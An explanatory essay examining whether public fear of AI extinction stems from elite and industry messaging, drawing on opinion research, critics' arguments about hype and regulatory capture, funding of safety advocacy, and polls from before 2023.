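# Does Public Fear of AI Extinction Come from Elite and Industry Messaging?

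## What does it mean to say that public fear of AI extinction comes from elites?

AI extinction concern is the worry or belief that artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity. Large shares of the public tell pollsters they worry about this, and so do many of the people who build the technology. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement (the CAIS statement) that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. According to Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, over 350 people signed it, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Microsoft's chief technology officer Kevin Scott.

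AI companies' warnings in 2023 that their own product might kill everyone started an argument about where the public's fear comes from. Critics say it comes from elites, meaning company leaders, prominent scientists, advocates, politicians and journalists whose public statements reach large audiences. Those who disagree point to polls from before the warnings, decades of films about murderous machines, and how little most people know of what experts have said.

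Some of the disagreement is about words. "The fear comes from elites" can mean at least four things, and evidence that refutes one of them may not refute the others.

### Four versions of the claim

Concern is manufactured if people who gain from it deliberately create it and it would not exist otherwise. Critics who treat the warnings as marketing often imply this. Dylan Baker, a research engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Popular Science that the CAIS statement was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". Baker's remark is about motive, not about whether people would be afraid without the campaign. If they were already afraid, a company that profits from their fear is exploiting it, and critics could be right about the company but wrong about where the fear came from.

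Messaging amplifies concern when it makes existing concern stronger, more common or more salient. Salience is how readily an issue comes to mind and how high it ranks among a person's concerns. To show amplification, a researcher needs to measure concern before the messaging and find a higher level afterwards. The speaker's motives don't matter, so a frightened scientist and a cynical executive can both amplify concern.

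Experts can also pass their concern on to the public sincerely. On this account, researchers became worried through their own work and said so, and the public took their word for it, much as people accept that asbestos is dangerous without reading the medical studies. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, described the CAIS statement as a "coming out" for some industry leaders and said that many people had such concerns in private. But experts disagree enormously. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, who thinks it is effectively zero. A public that trusted "the experts" would end up worried only if it heard more from the worried ones, and journalists and advocates have a good deal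 of influence over which experts the public hears.

The remaining version of the claim is about party politics. An elite cue is a signal from a trusted or distrusted public figure that people use to form an opinion without studying the issue. A party cue is an elite cue from a party leader. If this is how the fear spreads, people worry about AI, or dismiss the worry, because their party does.

More than one version of the claim can be true. Scientists may believe their warnings while executives repeat them for advantage, and both may sign the same statement. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff called the CAIS statement "just a form of bluffing", but he also told Popular Science that most of the people behind it "mean well".

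### How views spread from elites to the public

Long before the current argument about AI, political scientists, communication researchers and legal scholars developed three explanations of how this kind of influence works.

The best-known account of cue-taking is the political scientist John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), which starts from four premises. People differ greatly in how much attention they pay to politics, and so in how much they hear from elites. They react critically to what they hear only to the extent that they know something about public affairs. They seldom have fixed attitudes on particular issues, and form an answer when a question comes up. In doing so, they draw mostly on the ideas that are most salient to them at that moment. Zaller called this the Receive-Accept-Sample model, because people receive messages, accept some of them, and sample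 from those when they need an opinion.

Suppose a woman who knows little about AI saw a headline last week about a famous scientist's warning on the subject, and had no particular reason to reject it. When a pollster asks her whether AI could end humanity, she remembers the headline and says yes. Two months later, with a war on the front pages, she might say no. On Zaller's account, she answered truthfully both times but never had a settled opinion.

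Party cues are a special case. As *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion Reconsidered* summarises the idea, politicians use the media to tell Republicans or Democrats what their party's position is, and win their support that way. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, showed the effect of this in a 2008 survey of registered American voters. Among the quarter who scored highest on a test of political knowledge, 89% of those who did not want to pull out of Iraq also did not support government action on global warming, compared with 37% of those who did want to pull out. The two questions have no obvious logical connection, but the parties had taken opposite sides on both. Well-informed voters followed the party line most closely, presumably because they knew what it was.

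Zaller was careful about how much this proved, since well-informed people might reason for themselves from similar values and reach similar conclusions. Twenty years after the 1992 book, Zaller also thought it had understated opinions that elites cannot easily shape, such as hatred of taxes or fear of communism. Politicians often follow such opinions, so a senator who starts to warn about AI may be taking a cue from voters. *Limits of Elite Influence on Public Opinion* takes the criticism further, with evidence that American opinion in the months before the Iraq war did not move as Zaller's model would predict, and that people can sometimes weigh information without cues from party elites.

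Agenda-setting is the influence of news coverage on which issues people consider important. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw set out the idea in a 1972 article, *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*. During the 1968 presidential campaign, they had asked voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the most important issues of the day, and the answers closely matched the issues in the previous month's news. On this view, the press has a strong influence on which issues people think about and much less influence on their opinions about those issues.

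In *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, McCombs later counted more than 300 subsequent studies. Most found a correlation of at least +0.5 between the ranking of issues in the news and the public's ranking, where +1 would mean an identical order. The effect is weaker among people who find a topic irrelevant or think they already understand it. In one comparison, the correlation with newspaper coverage was +0.29 for people with little need for guidance and +0.68 for people with a high need. The effect can also be absent. American media covered President Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky relentlessly, but most of the public did not judge his presidency by it.

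Coverage also affects which aspects of an issue people focus on. Journalists can write about AI as a threat to jobs, a source of fake videos or a danger to the species, and readers tend to adopt the same emphasis. So heavy coverage of extinction warnings could lead many more people to think of extinction when AI comes up, without making any of them think it more likely.

Kuran and Sunstein introduced the availability cascade in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). They began from the availability heuristic, the mental shortcut by which people judge an event likely if examples come easily to mind. In a cascade, some people voice a fear, and others hear it, find it more plausible and repeat it, until it seems to be everywhere. Kuran and Sunstein used the example of Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State that stood on buried chemical waste. Three residents, A, B and C,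 say that the place is causing cancer, and D believes them because it seems unlikely that all three are wrong. This is the informational part of the cascade. The reputational part is that C may have had private doubts but went along with the claim so as not to seem stupid or callous, in which case D has mistaken C's politeness for evidence.

Kuran and Sunstein called people who try to start cascades on purpose "availability entrepreneurs." They wrote that these people may have any mixture of selfish and altruistic motives, and that their campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems. They also did not think it irrational to join an informational cascade. Most judgments about risk rest on trust in other people, since hardly anyone can investigate the risks themselves.

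A cascade can therefore spread a true warning as easily as a false one. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, applied this to AI, arguing that a warning's enormous reach is no evidence that it deserves more belief than an earlier one that few people saw. The same process can produce complacency. In a footnote, Kuran and Sunstein imagined a prominent newspaper columnist who mocks a fear, and people who share the fear but hide it to avoid annoying the columnist. Most of society may then dismiss a grave risk, so public calm is no better as evidence than public fear.

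### Four ways to measure the fear

Pollsters have measured concern about AI extinction in four main ways. In a prompted question, they name AI as a possible cause of extinction and ask how worried or how sure respondents are. They can also ask respondents to choose from a list of possible causes, such as nuclear war, climate change, a pandemic and AI. They can ask an open question about what might end humanity and count the respondents who mention AI unprompted. Or they can ask for a numerical probability that AI will cause extinction by some date.

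The choice among these can greatly affect the result. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a poll after the 2008 American presidential election that asked voters which issue had mattered most to their vote. Some chose from a list, and others answered in their own words. The economy got 58% from the list and 35% from the open question. Of those who answered in their own words, 43% named something that was not on the list, compared with only 8% of those who heard the list. The gap probably came from the question format rather than from any difference in how much the two groups cared about the economy.

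Each measure has its own distortions:

- Prompted questions are sensitive to wording. Pew found 68% support in January 2003 for military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule in Iraq, and 43% when interviewers added that American forces might suffer thousands of casualties. If the question is a statement to agree or disagree with, less informed people lean towards agreeing, which matters for a subject that few people know well.
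- Lists produce relative answers. The share who choose AI can fall because a war has made nuclear weapons more frightening, or because the pollster added another option, though nobody has become calmer about AI.
- Open questions catch only what is at the front of people's minds. More people also skip them, as Pew notes in *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates than others?*, because typing an answer takes more effort than ticking one.
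- Numerical answers depend heavily on the form of the number.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which described its 2022 tournament on the chances of global disasters in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, found an extreme case of that last problem. The institute asked 912 college graduates for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. It then gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median was then 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. An institute staff member wrote that the size of the gap had surprised the team. It is hard to call either figure the public's real estimate, because people who have never thought in small probabilities probably take their scale from the question, whether that is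 a range from 0 to 100 or a list that includes lightning.

Comparing groups is also difficult. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience of an event at Harvard estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, using a question adapted from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median researcher had answered 5%, while the median audience member, before the event began, chose the range from 40% to 60%. The audience had decided to attend, which probably explains much of the difference. But their question also specified "unimpeded" AI progress, they picked from ranges while the researchers wrote in a number, and more than two years of AI development separated the two surveys. Even within the 2023 survey, the mean was 16.2%, about three times the median, because a minority gave very high answers.

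Pollsters can therefore measure a rise or fall only by asking the same kind of sample the same question at two different times. Pew adds that the question should come at a similar point in the questionnaire and be asked by the same method, since people sometimes answer a live interviewer differently from a web form. If a survey one year used a prompted question and a survey another year used an open one, the difference in results mostly reflects the change in question rather than a change in opinion.

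### When the warnings came

To test any of the four versions, one has to know who said what and when.

- **October 2014 to January 2015:** Elon Musk compares work on AI to summoning a demon, the physicist Stephen Hawking tells the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, and Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates says that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, concerns him.
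- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes an open letter (the FLI letter) that calls for a six-month pause on training the most powerful AI systems.
- **May 2023:** Hinton leaves Google in order to speak freely about the risks. At the end of the month the CAIS statement appears.
- **May 2024:** Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike resign from the company. Leike writes that safety has "taken a backseat to shiny products".
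- **February 2026:** Mrinank Sharma resigns from the safeguards team at Anthropic, another leading AI company, with a warning that "the world is in peril".
- **July 2026:** More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies ask the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.
- **September 2026:** Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic and accuses it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

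A poll from 2018 predates ChatGPT and the warnings of 2023, so it can serve as a baseline for the CAIS statement, but not for elite warnings in general, because Hawking, Musk and Gates had already made headlines around the world with theirs. The FLI letter, Hinton's departure and the CAIS statement all came within three months in spring 2023, soon after millions of people had tried ChatGPT. Polls from late 2022 and the following summer could therefore show that worry rose, but not which event raised it.

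The warnings also differed in reach. Lichtenberg reports that Leike's resignation post drew 6.1 million views and Sharma's roughly 1 million, while Coxon's drew more than 100 million within days. View counts are a poor measure of how many people saw a post, and some of Coxon's audience may have been more receptive because local fights over data centres had already turned them against the industry. Still, if messaging drives the fear, it should have risen more in September 2026 than in February.

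### What each version predicts

The predictions below follow from the definitions and from the research on opinion. Each row describes the evidence to expect if that version alone explains the public's fear.

| If the concern is... | Polls taken before the warnings | Timing of changes | Experiments | What worried people know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufactured | Few people worry | Worry appears after the campaign starts and fades if it stops | A warning creates worry in people who had little; news of the speaker's financial interest undoes much of it | Nearly all have met the warnings, directly or second-hand |
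| Amplified | Many people already worry | Worry climbs from that baseline after bursts of warnings, and salience climbs most | A warning adds somewhat to the worry that a comparison group already has | Some worried people have never heard the warnings; those who have heard them worry more on average |
| Passed on sincerely from experts | Experts worry in private while most of the public does not | Public worry follows expert opinion after a delay, upwards and downwards | Independent scientists persuade better than other speakers; news that experts disagree weakens the effect | They know that experts are worried, even if they cannot say why |
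| A party cue | Supporters of different parties worry about equally | A gap opens when party leaders take sides | The same warning moves the speaker's supporters and opponents apart | The gap is widest among people who follow politics closely |

If elites had nothing to do with the fear, polls should show substantial concern from the start, with little change after any date on the timeline, and worried people should be no more familiar with the warnings than anyone else. Experiments are less useful for ruling this out, because an experiment can show that warnings raise concern even if participants' existing concern came from somewhere else.

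The rows for manufactured and sincerely transmitted concern are similar because the public's part is almost the same in both. People hear a warning and believe it. The difference is in what the speakers privately think and stand to gain, which a survey of the public cannot measure.

The last column is the easiest to read too much into. A worried person who has never heard of the CAIS statement could have picked up the worry from a friend who had read about it, so that person is not necessarily a counterexample to theories of elite influence. Kuran and Sunstein described a Love Canal resident, Barbara Quimby, who wept in front of television cameras about the contamination. She had tested no water samples, and her fears rested on what her acquaintances seemed to think and what the news reported. Not knowing the source of a warning is much stronger evidence against direct influence than against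 indirect influence.

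## Why do critics say the industry promotes extinction fears, and does it gain from them?

Critics of the AI industry say it spreads fear of extinction because it gains from the fear, but they disagree about what it gains. Some consider the warnings a form of advertising. Others think the warnings draw attention away from harm AI already does, or lead to rules that keep competitors out. Critics also make a related accusation about the wealthy donors who pay for AI safety advocacy.

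### Extinction as advertising

In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, wrote that some critics of a new technology believe the dramatic claims in a start-up's press release and simply turn the promised benefits into risks. Vinsel called this "criti-hype", meaning "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Vinsel's essay, which *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* quotes at length, was mostly about journalists and academics, some of whom won research grants this way. By June 2023 Vice was applying the term to AI extinction, with Vinsel as its guest.

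Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), make a similar argument about the companies themselves. In KQED's 2025 podcast episode *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender said that people who predict doom and people who predict utopia hold "the same position with just a different twist at the end". Both groups believe that AI is imminent and inevitable, and they differ only on whether it will kill everyone or solve every problem. Saying that a system could kill everyone is therefore also a boast about its power. In Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026), Bender translated what companies mean by "AI" as "venture capitalists, please give us money".

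The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who founded DAIR, holds the same view. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accused Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of marketing faulty and unreliable systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent".

Serazio (2026), who teaches communication at Boston College, explained in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* how extinction warnings might work as a sales pitch. AI is extremely expensive and its business model is still speculative, so investors and customers have to believe that it will become enormously capable. Warning that AI could end civilisation suggests that it could easily handle everyday tasks such as answering emails. Serazio thinks the warnings help to sell AI whether or not the speakers intend them to, and that the danger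 may also be real.

The critics' argument is weaker if the systems really are powerful, because then a company that calls them powerful is describing its product accurately. In 2023 Bender and Hanna compared language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls that cannot understand or reason. Models have since improved, and that view is now much harder to defend. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* pointed out in September 2026 that the big labs work with models for weeks before the public sees them, and have early training data on future models months in advance. Their staff may be alarmed by things outsiders can't check, which makes it hard to tell an honest warning from an exaggerated one.

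Another reply came from the journalist Garrison Lovely, who argued in The Obsolete Newsletter in late 2024 that if extinction talk were good for business, most heads of large technology companies would use it, and they don't. Microsoft's Satya Nadella said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. Mark Zuckerberg, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, answered "more hysterical". Amazon's Jeff Bezos called the idea overhyped. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large models, compared AI to a microwave oven. Musk was the only serving head of a Big Tech company who had explicitly said that AI might end humanity. Nvidia's market value had grown from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT's release, so its chief executive clearly did not need to frighten investors to attract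 them.

This is good evidence against an industry-wide campaign, but weaker evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft and Amazon had profitable businesses before the AI boom, and Nvidia sells chips across the industry. A young company that spends far more than it earns depends on investors' belief in what it will build, so it has more to gain from extravagant claims of any kind. Lovely agreed, in a reply to a commenter, that OpenAI had probably gained more than anyone else from this kind of hype.

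Advertisements are a good guide to what AI companies think will sell to the general public, and they mostly promote convenience. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. In some of them, people use AI to organise a book club or write a eulogy. If companies do use extinction as a sales pitch, they are probably aiming it at investors and recruits.

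Warnings may also help the companies justify their work to themselves and others. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour asked why anyone would build something with a 10% chance of killing everyone. He answered that the risk is the justification, because if conscientious people don't build AI, worse people will. This kind of fear was part of the case for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to Google's DeepMind.

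### Drawing attention away from present harms

Bender and Hanna made this argument in their 2023 *Scientific American* article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They listed harms AI was already causing, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by software that manages workers. They wrote that corporate labs use "pseudoscientific research reports" to direct regulators towards imaginary scenarios instead. As an example, they cited the summer of 2023, when AI executives met President Biden and made voluntary commitments that hinted at theoretical catastrophes rather than existing problems. Bender and Hanna considered these commitments toothless.

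Hanna gave KQED another example. In late 2023 Chuck Schumer, then US Senate majority leader, asked participants at an official AI forum for their "p(doom)", the probability they put on an AI catastrophe. Hanna thought this was the wrong question when armies were using automated systems to choose targets and schools were using them to assess exams.

Critics made this argument before the CAIS statement. When the FLI letter appeared in March 2023, Bender, Gebru and two co-authors of a well-known paper on the dangers of language models responded with DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They wrote that the harms of AI "are real and present" and come from the people and companies that deploy it. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

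Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety replied to this kind of criticism in Popular Science, saying it would be reckless to attend only to present harms and also reckless to ignore them. That addresses a charge of indifference, but Bender and Hanna's point is that time is limited. For example, a senator who spends an afternoon on p(doom) has less time for wrongful arrests.

The claim that extinction talk has crowded out every other concern about AI does not fit the events of the following three years. According to Axios, the backlash against AI until September 2026 was mostly about lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centres, even though the public had by then heard several rounds of extinction warnings. The warnings could still have made people or legislators care less about these nearer harms than they otherwise would have, and experiments can test whether they have this effect.

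Bender and Hanna also say little about intent. Even if the warnings distracted regulators, a company head who sincerely feared extinction would have talked about it just as much.

### Rules that keep rivals out

Critics who otherwise have little in common accuse AI companies of using extinction fears to achieve regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it.

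In October 2023, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, accused the largest technology companies of spreading the "bad idea that AI could make us go extinct" because they wanted governments to regulate AI strictly, Business Insider reported. Strict rules cost a large company relatively little but could destroy a small one or a group that gives its software away, and Ng said that some large companies would rather not compete with open-source AI. Ng once taught Altman at Stanford, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023), but the two reached very different conclusions about the danger.

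The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had used an older comparison that June in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. During Prohibition, American Baptists campaigned against alcohol because they believed it was wrong, and bootleggers profited from the ban. Andreessen (2023) argued that the campaign for AI regulation includes the same two groups. In the passage that SiliconANGLE (2023) quoted, he calls the Baptists "naive ideologues" and the bootleggers "cynical operators" who usually end up with a cartel. The comparison allows that some people who warn about AI are sincere, which makes it more plausible than Ng's accusation. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, so he also had a financial interest in light regulation.

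In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was spreading fear as part of a strategy of regulatory capture, and blamed it for a wave of state laws that he said hurt start-ups. Amodei replied that the California safety law Anthropic had supported, SB 53, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. A law with that exemption would do little to hurt start-ups, although it might still slow a large competitor that cared less about safety than Anthropic does.

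Gebru also uses the phrase "regulatory capture", but she fears that the companies will get almost no rules, whereas Ng and Andreessen feared that they would get strict ones. She told Democracy Now! that the companies lobby for "self-policing and self-regulation" so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws.

The history of California's Senate Bill 1047 helps to choose between these accounts. The bill, which the state legislature passed in 2024, was the first serious American attempt to impose binding safety requirements on the developers of the most powerful models. Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed it, as The Obsolete Newsletter reported, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. If OpenAI had been warning about extinction to obtain strict regulation, we would expect it to have supported the bill. Its opposition fits Gebru's account better, since a company might talk about distant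 dangers and voluntary promises while fighting a law that would soon bind it. It also fits a simpler account, in which the fear is genuine but the company, like most companies, dislikes regulation.

### Who pays for the warnings, and for the replies

The researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, instead blames a small number of rich donors. She argues that they built a network of institutes, fellowships and campaigns that made extinction a respectable subject. Many of these donors belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and considers AI one of the most serious threats to humanity.

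The organisations behind the two main warnings of 2023 had received large donations. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that the Musk Foundation gave the Future of Life Institute €3,531,696 in 2021. The same year, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the institute tokens worth about $665 million at the time. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave the Center for AI Safety about $5 million in 2022.

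Musk's donation is the easiest to connect to a commercial motive. He co-founded OpenAI and left on bad terms in 2018. He later signed the FLI letter, which called for a pause on training anything more powerful than OpenAI's best model, and started a rival company, xAI, the same year. It is much harder to see what Buterin stood to gain.

The funding shows that donors helped produce the messaging, as they do for most causes, but the fear might have existed without them. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* traces much of the thinking to LessWrong, a web forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, whose members worried about AI years before there was an industry to promote. The article also names Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive whose exchange collapsed in 2022, as a major backer of effective altruism. It suggests that he and Musk gained publicity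 from predicting an AI apocalypse, but adds that they "might actually believe it, too".

Industry money also pays for the opposite message, so the public has been hearing from more than one well-funded side. In August 2025 Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of a new super PAC called Leading the Future. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on American elections, and this one started with more than $100 million in commitments and supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI. OpenAI's chief executive had signed the CAIS statement two years earlier. This funding is hard to compare with the safety donations, because a gift to an institute may last for decades and pay for many kinds of work, while a super PAC spends most of its money around elections.

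### Do the company leaders believe it?

The best evidence that these fears are sincere is what people said before they had anything to sell. In February 2015, almost a year before OpenAI's founding, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That June, he said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies". Lovely guessed that Altman meant it, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom's influential book *Superintelligence* had come out the year before. But the February post is better evidence, because by June Altman was already co-founding OpenAI, and a founder who needs money and recruits can benefit from making the stakes sound high.

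Altman's later statements changed with OpenAI's fortunes. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* recalls that he described the bad outcome as "lights out for all of us" in early 2023. By November of that year, he said he did not think everyone would go extinct, and the only harm mentioned in his optimistic September 2024 essay was disruption to jobs. A month later, Amodei published a long essay about the benefits of AI, partly to correct his reputation as a doomer.

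One commenter on Lovely's article thought Altman's record was what one would expect from somebody who used the fear to win support for OpenAI and dropped it once safety became expensive. Lovely thought pressure from investors, lawyers and possible regulation had made sincere people more guarded. Lovely also mentioned a third explanation, that the leaders had looked at how AI was developing and sincerely changed their minds. The softening of their warnings fits all three explanations, but it counts against the idea that the leaders of 2024 saw extinction as their best advertisement.

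Private behaviour is more informative, though the reports are second-hand. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because lawmakers might conclude that companies like Facebook would harm the world. Google's co-founder Larry Page reportedly believed that AI could kill everyone and dismissed efforts to prevent it as "sentimental nonsense". An employee of a leading AI company, who had discussed the matter privately with "basically everyone relevant", told Lovely that the concern was "usually" genuine. This is weak evidence by itself, since an anonymous insider has reasons to defend colleagues. But Zuckerberg's request is hard to explain if frightening people was good for business.

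Employees have sometimes warned about AI against their own financial interest. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he gave up shares that would have become his about two months later, according to 爱范儿's *Anthropic研究员辞职刷屏，4天7位AI大牛警告，AI或灭绝人类？* (2026). Coxon said this left him no motive to talk up the company's value. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on keeping AI systems' goals in line with human intentions, publicly agreed that the danger was real and stayed in the job. Even Seymour, who called the warnings a sales pitch, did not doubt that both men spoke in good faith. Their sincerity doesn't prove that Altman or Amodei is sincere, but it makes it less likely that the marketing department invented the idea.

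### What the warnings have cost the industry

By September 2026 the AI companies did not seem to think they were winning over the public. Axios described the labs as "in full panic" over the public's dislike of AI and hatred of data centres, and unsure how to advertise the benefits while the news was full of stories about rogue systems. Their worst case was that both political parties would rush to slow or stop AI before the November elections. Axios wrote that when a company warns of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development, critics hear "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing". Capital Brief had little sympathy with founders who had told the public for years that their product might replace or kill people, and who "now seem baffled" when people believe them.

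The warnings cannot be the whole reason for the dislike, because Axios dated the labs' panic to before Coxon's resignation and attributed much of the earlier anger to material costs. But the warnings seem to have made regulation more likely. Within a day of the resignation, Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who strongly supports the race with China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were necessary. A company that wanted lenient treatment from Congress would not have planned to provoke that response.

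Serazio noted in October that both OpenAI and Anthropic were considering stock market listings at around a trillion dollars. The warnings may have helped the companies with investors while hurting them with voters. But investors may instead have ignored the warnings and wanted the shares for other reasons, since they apparently did not need warnings from Nvidia to want its shares.

Why the companies warn of extinction is a separate question from whether their warnings frighten the public. Amodei had been giving Axios warnings like Coxon's for years, but the post that got 142 million views on X came from a junior researcher who was leaving Anthropic after four months. A frightened researcher with nothing to sell can alarm more people than a cynical executive who warns of extinction to impress investors. To find out whether the warnings made people afraid, we need to know how many were already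 worried before Altman and the others signed the CAIS statement.

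## Were people worried about AI extinction before 2023?

Many people were. Between December 2014 and April 2019, pollsters in the United States and Britain asked directly at least six times whether AI threatened humanity, and between 27% and 57% of respondents said that it did or that the idea worried them. But when YouGov asked Britons to choose the most likely causes of human extinction from a list, only 5% chose robots or AI in 2016, and 7% in January 2022.

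### The record before Hawking's warning

No pollster seems to have asked a national sample about extinction by AI before December 2014, and most older polls about computers were about work and everyday life. In 1965 Louis Harris & Associates asked Americans whether they felt threatened by automation at work, and 8% said yes, according to Marist Poll's *Time Machine*. In 1971 Time magazine and AFIPS, a federation of American computing societies, found that 54% of adults agreed that computers dehumanised society by treating everyone as a number. Four years later, 37% of the adults in Creative Computing's *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976) agreed with the same statement.

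Some researchers found a vaguer unease about the machines themselves. A 1970 study in North America concluded that people saw computers either as "beneficial tools of mankind" or as "awesome thinking machines". About ten years later, *A survey of attitudes toward computers* found that Australian respondents were uneasy about the control computers could have over their lives. Such unease is very different from thinking that computers could kill everyone.

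In May 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. An ABC news broadcast that week, included in a Retro Report documentary, referred to "old fears of superhuman machines crushing the human spirit". The journalists evidently expected viewers to recognise the fear, but no pollster seems to have measured it. After another IBM computer, Watson, won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, Pew asked Americans how much they had heard about it. More than half had heard at least a little, which measures attention rather than fear.

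The most useful early poll is from 1987, when the polling firm Cambridge Reports asked Americans what effect artificially intelligent computers would have on society. 39% expected more harm than good, 20% expected more good than harm and 29% expected equal amounts of each. Monmouth University Polling Institute's *The Good and Mostly Bad of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) repeated the question and got 42%, 11% and 43%, in the same order. Pessimism about thinking machines was almost as common in 1987 as it was a few months after Hawking's warning. But harm can mean many things, and 72% of the people in the 2015 poll thought such machines would hurt jobs and the economy. The 1987 poll suggests that many Americans were ready to believe bad things about AI, but it doesn't show that they feared extinction.

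### What the polls of 2014 to 2019 found

YouGov asked the first extinction question in the same month as Hawking's warning. It asked Americans whether they agreed with his prediction that AI could end humanity. *Four out of ten under-30s think that artificial intelligence will probably lead* reports that 27% thought it probably would and 50% thought it probably would not. Many of the doubters must still have expected full AI, because 78% of respondents thought scientists would develop it some day.

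About four months later, Monmouth telephoned 1,005 American adults and asked how worried they were that intelligent machines could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Sixteen percent were very worried and 28% somewhat worried, which gives the often-quoted 44%. The order of the questions may have raised this figure, because respondents had just spent several minutes thinking about dangerous machines. Monmouth had first asked whether it was a good idea to let armed drones decide which buildings to attack, and to let machines make safety decisions at nuclear power plants.

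The two polls also show opposite age patterns. In the poll about Hawking's prediction, 38% of under-30s agreed with him, compared with 17% of over-65s. In Monmouth's poll, 42% of under-35s were worried, compared with 49% of those aged 55 and over. Young people may have found the prediction more plausible than older people did, but less upsetting. Many people may also have had no settled opinion and answered with whatever came to mind, as Zaller's model would predict.

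In March 2016 the British Science Association published a survey in which 36% of the British public said the development of AI threatened humanity's long-term survival. Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016) also reports that 60% expected robots and AI to reduce the number of jobs within ten years. YouGov did the polling, according to Business Insider India's *Over a third of people think AI poses a threat to humanity* (2016). Rugg's *Survey Says* reports a separate Sky News survey, which found that almost half of Britons were afraid robots could wipe out humanity.

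In 2017, the pollster Morning Consult tested a much stronger statement, that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat. Of the 2,200 Americans it asked, 50% agreed and 31% disagreed, according to AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022). It is hard to believe that half of Americans ranked AI above nuclear war. Nearly half told Morning Consult the same year that they were unfamiliar with AI, so the agree-or-disagree format probably inflated the result.

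Two other American polls show how much the results depend on whether people can say they don't know. In May 2018 Brookings, a Washington think tank, asked internet users whether AI was a threat to human beings. Of those asked, 32% said it was, 24% said it was not, and 44% did not know or did not answer. In April 2019 HarrisX, polling for the website ScottRasmussen.com, reported that 57% of registered voters saw AI as at least somewhat of a threat to the human race and 43% did not, with nobody undecided. Among people who gave an opinion in the Brookings poll, the share who saw a threat was also 57% (32 out of 56 percentage points). The exact match is partly luck, since the wording and the samples differed, but the treatment of undecided people could account for the whole gap between 32% and 57%.

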